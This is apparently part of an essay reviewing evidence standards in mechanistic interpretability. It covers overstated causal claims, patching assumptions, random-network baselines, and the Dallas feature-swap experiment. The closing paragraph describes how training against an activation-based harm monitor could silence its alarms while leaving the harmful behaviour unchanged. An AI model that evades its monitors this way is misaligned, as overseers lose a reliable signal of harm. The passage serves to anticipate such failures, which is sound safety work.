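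In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. Of these, 76 were one rung too high, typically because a paper described a patching result with a word like "encodes" or called its finding "the circuit". Another 23 were two rungs too high, for example when a paper used only a probe to claim that a model "encodes" something.

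The 23 papers are the clearest cases because they had no intervention to support the claim. For the others, "counterfactual" is a misleading name for what is missing. "Encodes" is a claim about content and "the circuit" can be a claim about uniqueness, and rerunning one prompt any number of times would not establish either. The total also depends on how the study classified wording. It falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" do not count as overstatement by themselves, and the study treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". Language models did most of the classifying, with only moderate agreement on how strong the wording was. The study is better evidence of how easily readers could misunderstand papers than of how often the papers are wrong.

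Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked instead for the assumptions on which causal claims depend. For activation patching they list three:

- The proposed circuit includes all the causal pathways.
- The patch doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant.
- The output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

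Lin and Liu chose ten well-known papers, and one person coded them. None had a section on the assumptions needed to identify a cause, although six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu's complaint, which they summarise as "Validation is not identification," is that five of the papers treated a good score on some test, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without saying why the score would identify the cause.

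They also report that none of 30 papers in a second audit had a dedicated section on assumptions. This finding adds little, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could not appear. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, and the number of papers that substituted a test score for an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, but its sample was small and not random.

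Lin and Liu take their proposal from econometrics, where researchers state the assumptions under which they can infer a cause from their data. Economists need these assumptions partly because they often cannot run experiments. An interpretability researcher who overwrites an activation does not need them to conclude that the overwriting changed the output. They matter when the researcher also claims that the activation is part of the model's normal mechanism, or that it represents a certain concept.

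An unstated assumption that components' effects add up can mislead when the components interact. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain that activation patching estimates a component's *natural indirect effect*, roughly the effect that passes through that component, and warn of hidden interaction effects. The equality network shows such an effect when we patch from 1, 0, 1, 0 into 0, 0, 0, 0. Copying either H1 or H3 alone raises Y by 0.01. Copying both lowers Y by 1.98, whereas adding the separate effects would predict a rise of 0.02.

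Differences in method can also make findings hard to compare. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but used methods too inconsistent for a comparison. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines through continuous, collaborative review.

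### Dead salmon and rival explanations

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* produces a similar result with a copy of BERT with random weights. When the network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of a network and checking whether the trained one gives a clearly stronger result. Twenty randomised versions are enough for the usual 5% threshold, since the smallest possible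 p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

This comparison tests a different claim from the one an ablation tests. Changing a unit in a random network can still change the output, so the unit is a difference-maker, but it would be false to say that the network contains a mechanism for judging film reviews. An intervention study that claims to have found something training produced therefore needs the randomised comparison as well.

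Correcting for chance does not help when several explanations fit equally well. In the duplicate network, A alone or B alone is enough for a "yes", so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return either one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would choose between rival explanations by virtues such as simplicity, but A and B are equally simple. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. More varied interventions can shrink that set. For example, setting both H1 and H2 to 1 separated two descriptions that agreed on every input.

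The paper accepts that researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once they have made these choices, which explanation does best is objective. A realist may reply that a network implements one particular algorithm regardless of which questions researchers choose. The problem of rival explanations remains, because the realist also needs evidence that singles out this algorithm.

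### What the Dallas experiment supports

In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues swapped Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features for California ones, which changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". By the standards above, this directly supports the contrastive causal claim that, on that prompt, the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because the Texas features were active rather than the California ones. Because the prompt stayed the same, this is also a counterfactual claim about that run. The result counts against the idea that the answer depends only on a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin", since such a link would not have produced "Sacramento" when the features changed.

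The swap does not show that the Texas features were necessary, because it suppressed them and activated the California features at the same time. Strongly activated California features might have produced "Sacramento" even if the Texas features had stayed on. To test necessity, researchers would have to suppress the Texas features without adding anything. Even then, a memorised link could exist alongside the two-step route and supply the answer when that route fails. They would have to block both to find out how much each contributes.

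Calling these features a representation of Texas is a stronger claim. Harding's information criterion requires them to track Texas across many inputs, and the swap is evidence that the model uses them. To test for misrepresentation, we could look for a case where the model picks the wrong state. Most of Kansas City's people live in Missouri, whose capital is Jefferson City. If the model answered "Topeka" for the Missouri city, and its Kansas features were active, we could replace them with Missouri features and see whether the answer changed to "Jefferson City."

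One swap also doesn't show that the model usually finds capitals this way, or that these features are the only good way to divide up its activations. Trying other Texan cities and other questions about Texas would test how stable the route is. The team's method worked well on only a minority of prompts, so the successful cases may not be typical.

A more careful description can narrow a claim, as a debate about introspection shows. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic intervened on language models' internal states to study whether the models can introspect. Williams and colleagues recount that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald distinguished noticing *that* something has altered one's internal state from having direct access to *what* has been put there, and showed that Lindsey's results establish only the first.

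### Can usefulness replace a full mechanism?

Some researchers doubt that they need to settle these questions. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that the field should judge methods by their results on measurable tasks where success would bring it closer to its ultimate goal. Internal scores, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, had turned out to be poor evidence of what a model had learned. A method that catches more harmful requests has at least some practical value.

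Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real task. For instance, probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the inputs changed. We should expect success elsewhere only if we have reason to think the method did not rely on a feature peculiar to the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatists' aims but adds that results that look useful must still be compared with results from randomised networks.

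Some tools can be useful without any account of the mechanism. For example, a monitor that reads a model's activations and warns of harmful behaviour only has to predict the behaviour, as a barometer predicts a storm, without identifying its cause. But a barometer is useful only while air pressure controls its dial. Similarly, if developers trained a model until the monitor stopped raising alarms, they might change what the monitor reads and leave the behaviour as it was. To anticipate such failures, they need to know what the reading depends on and whether the behaviour depends on the same thing. Finding out requires interventions, but far less than a complete account of the network.
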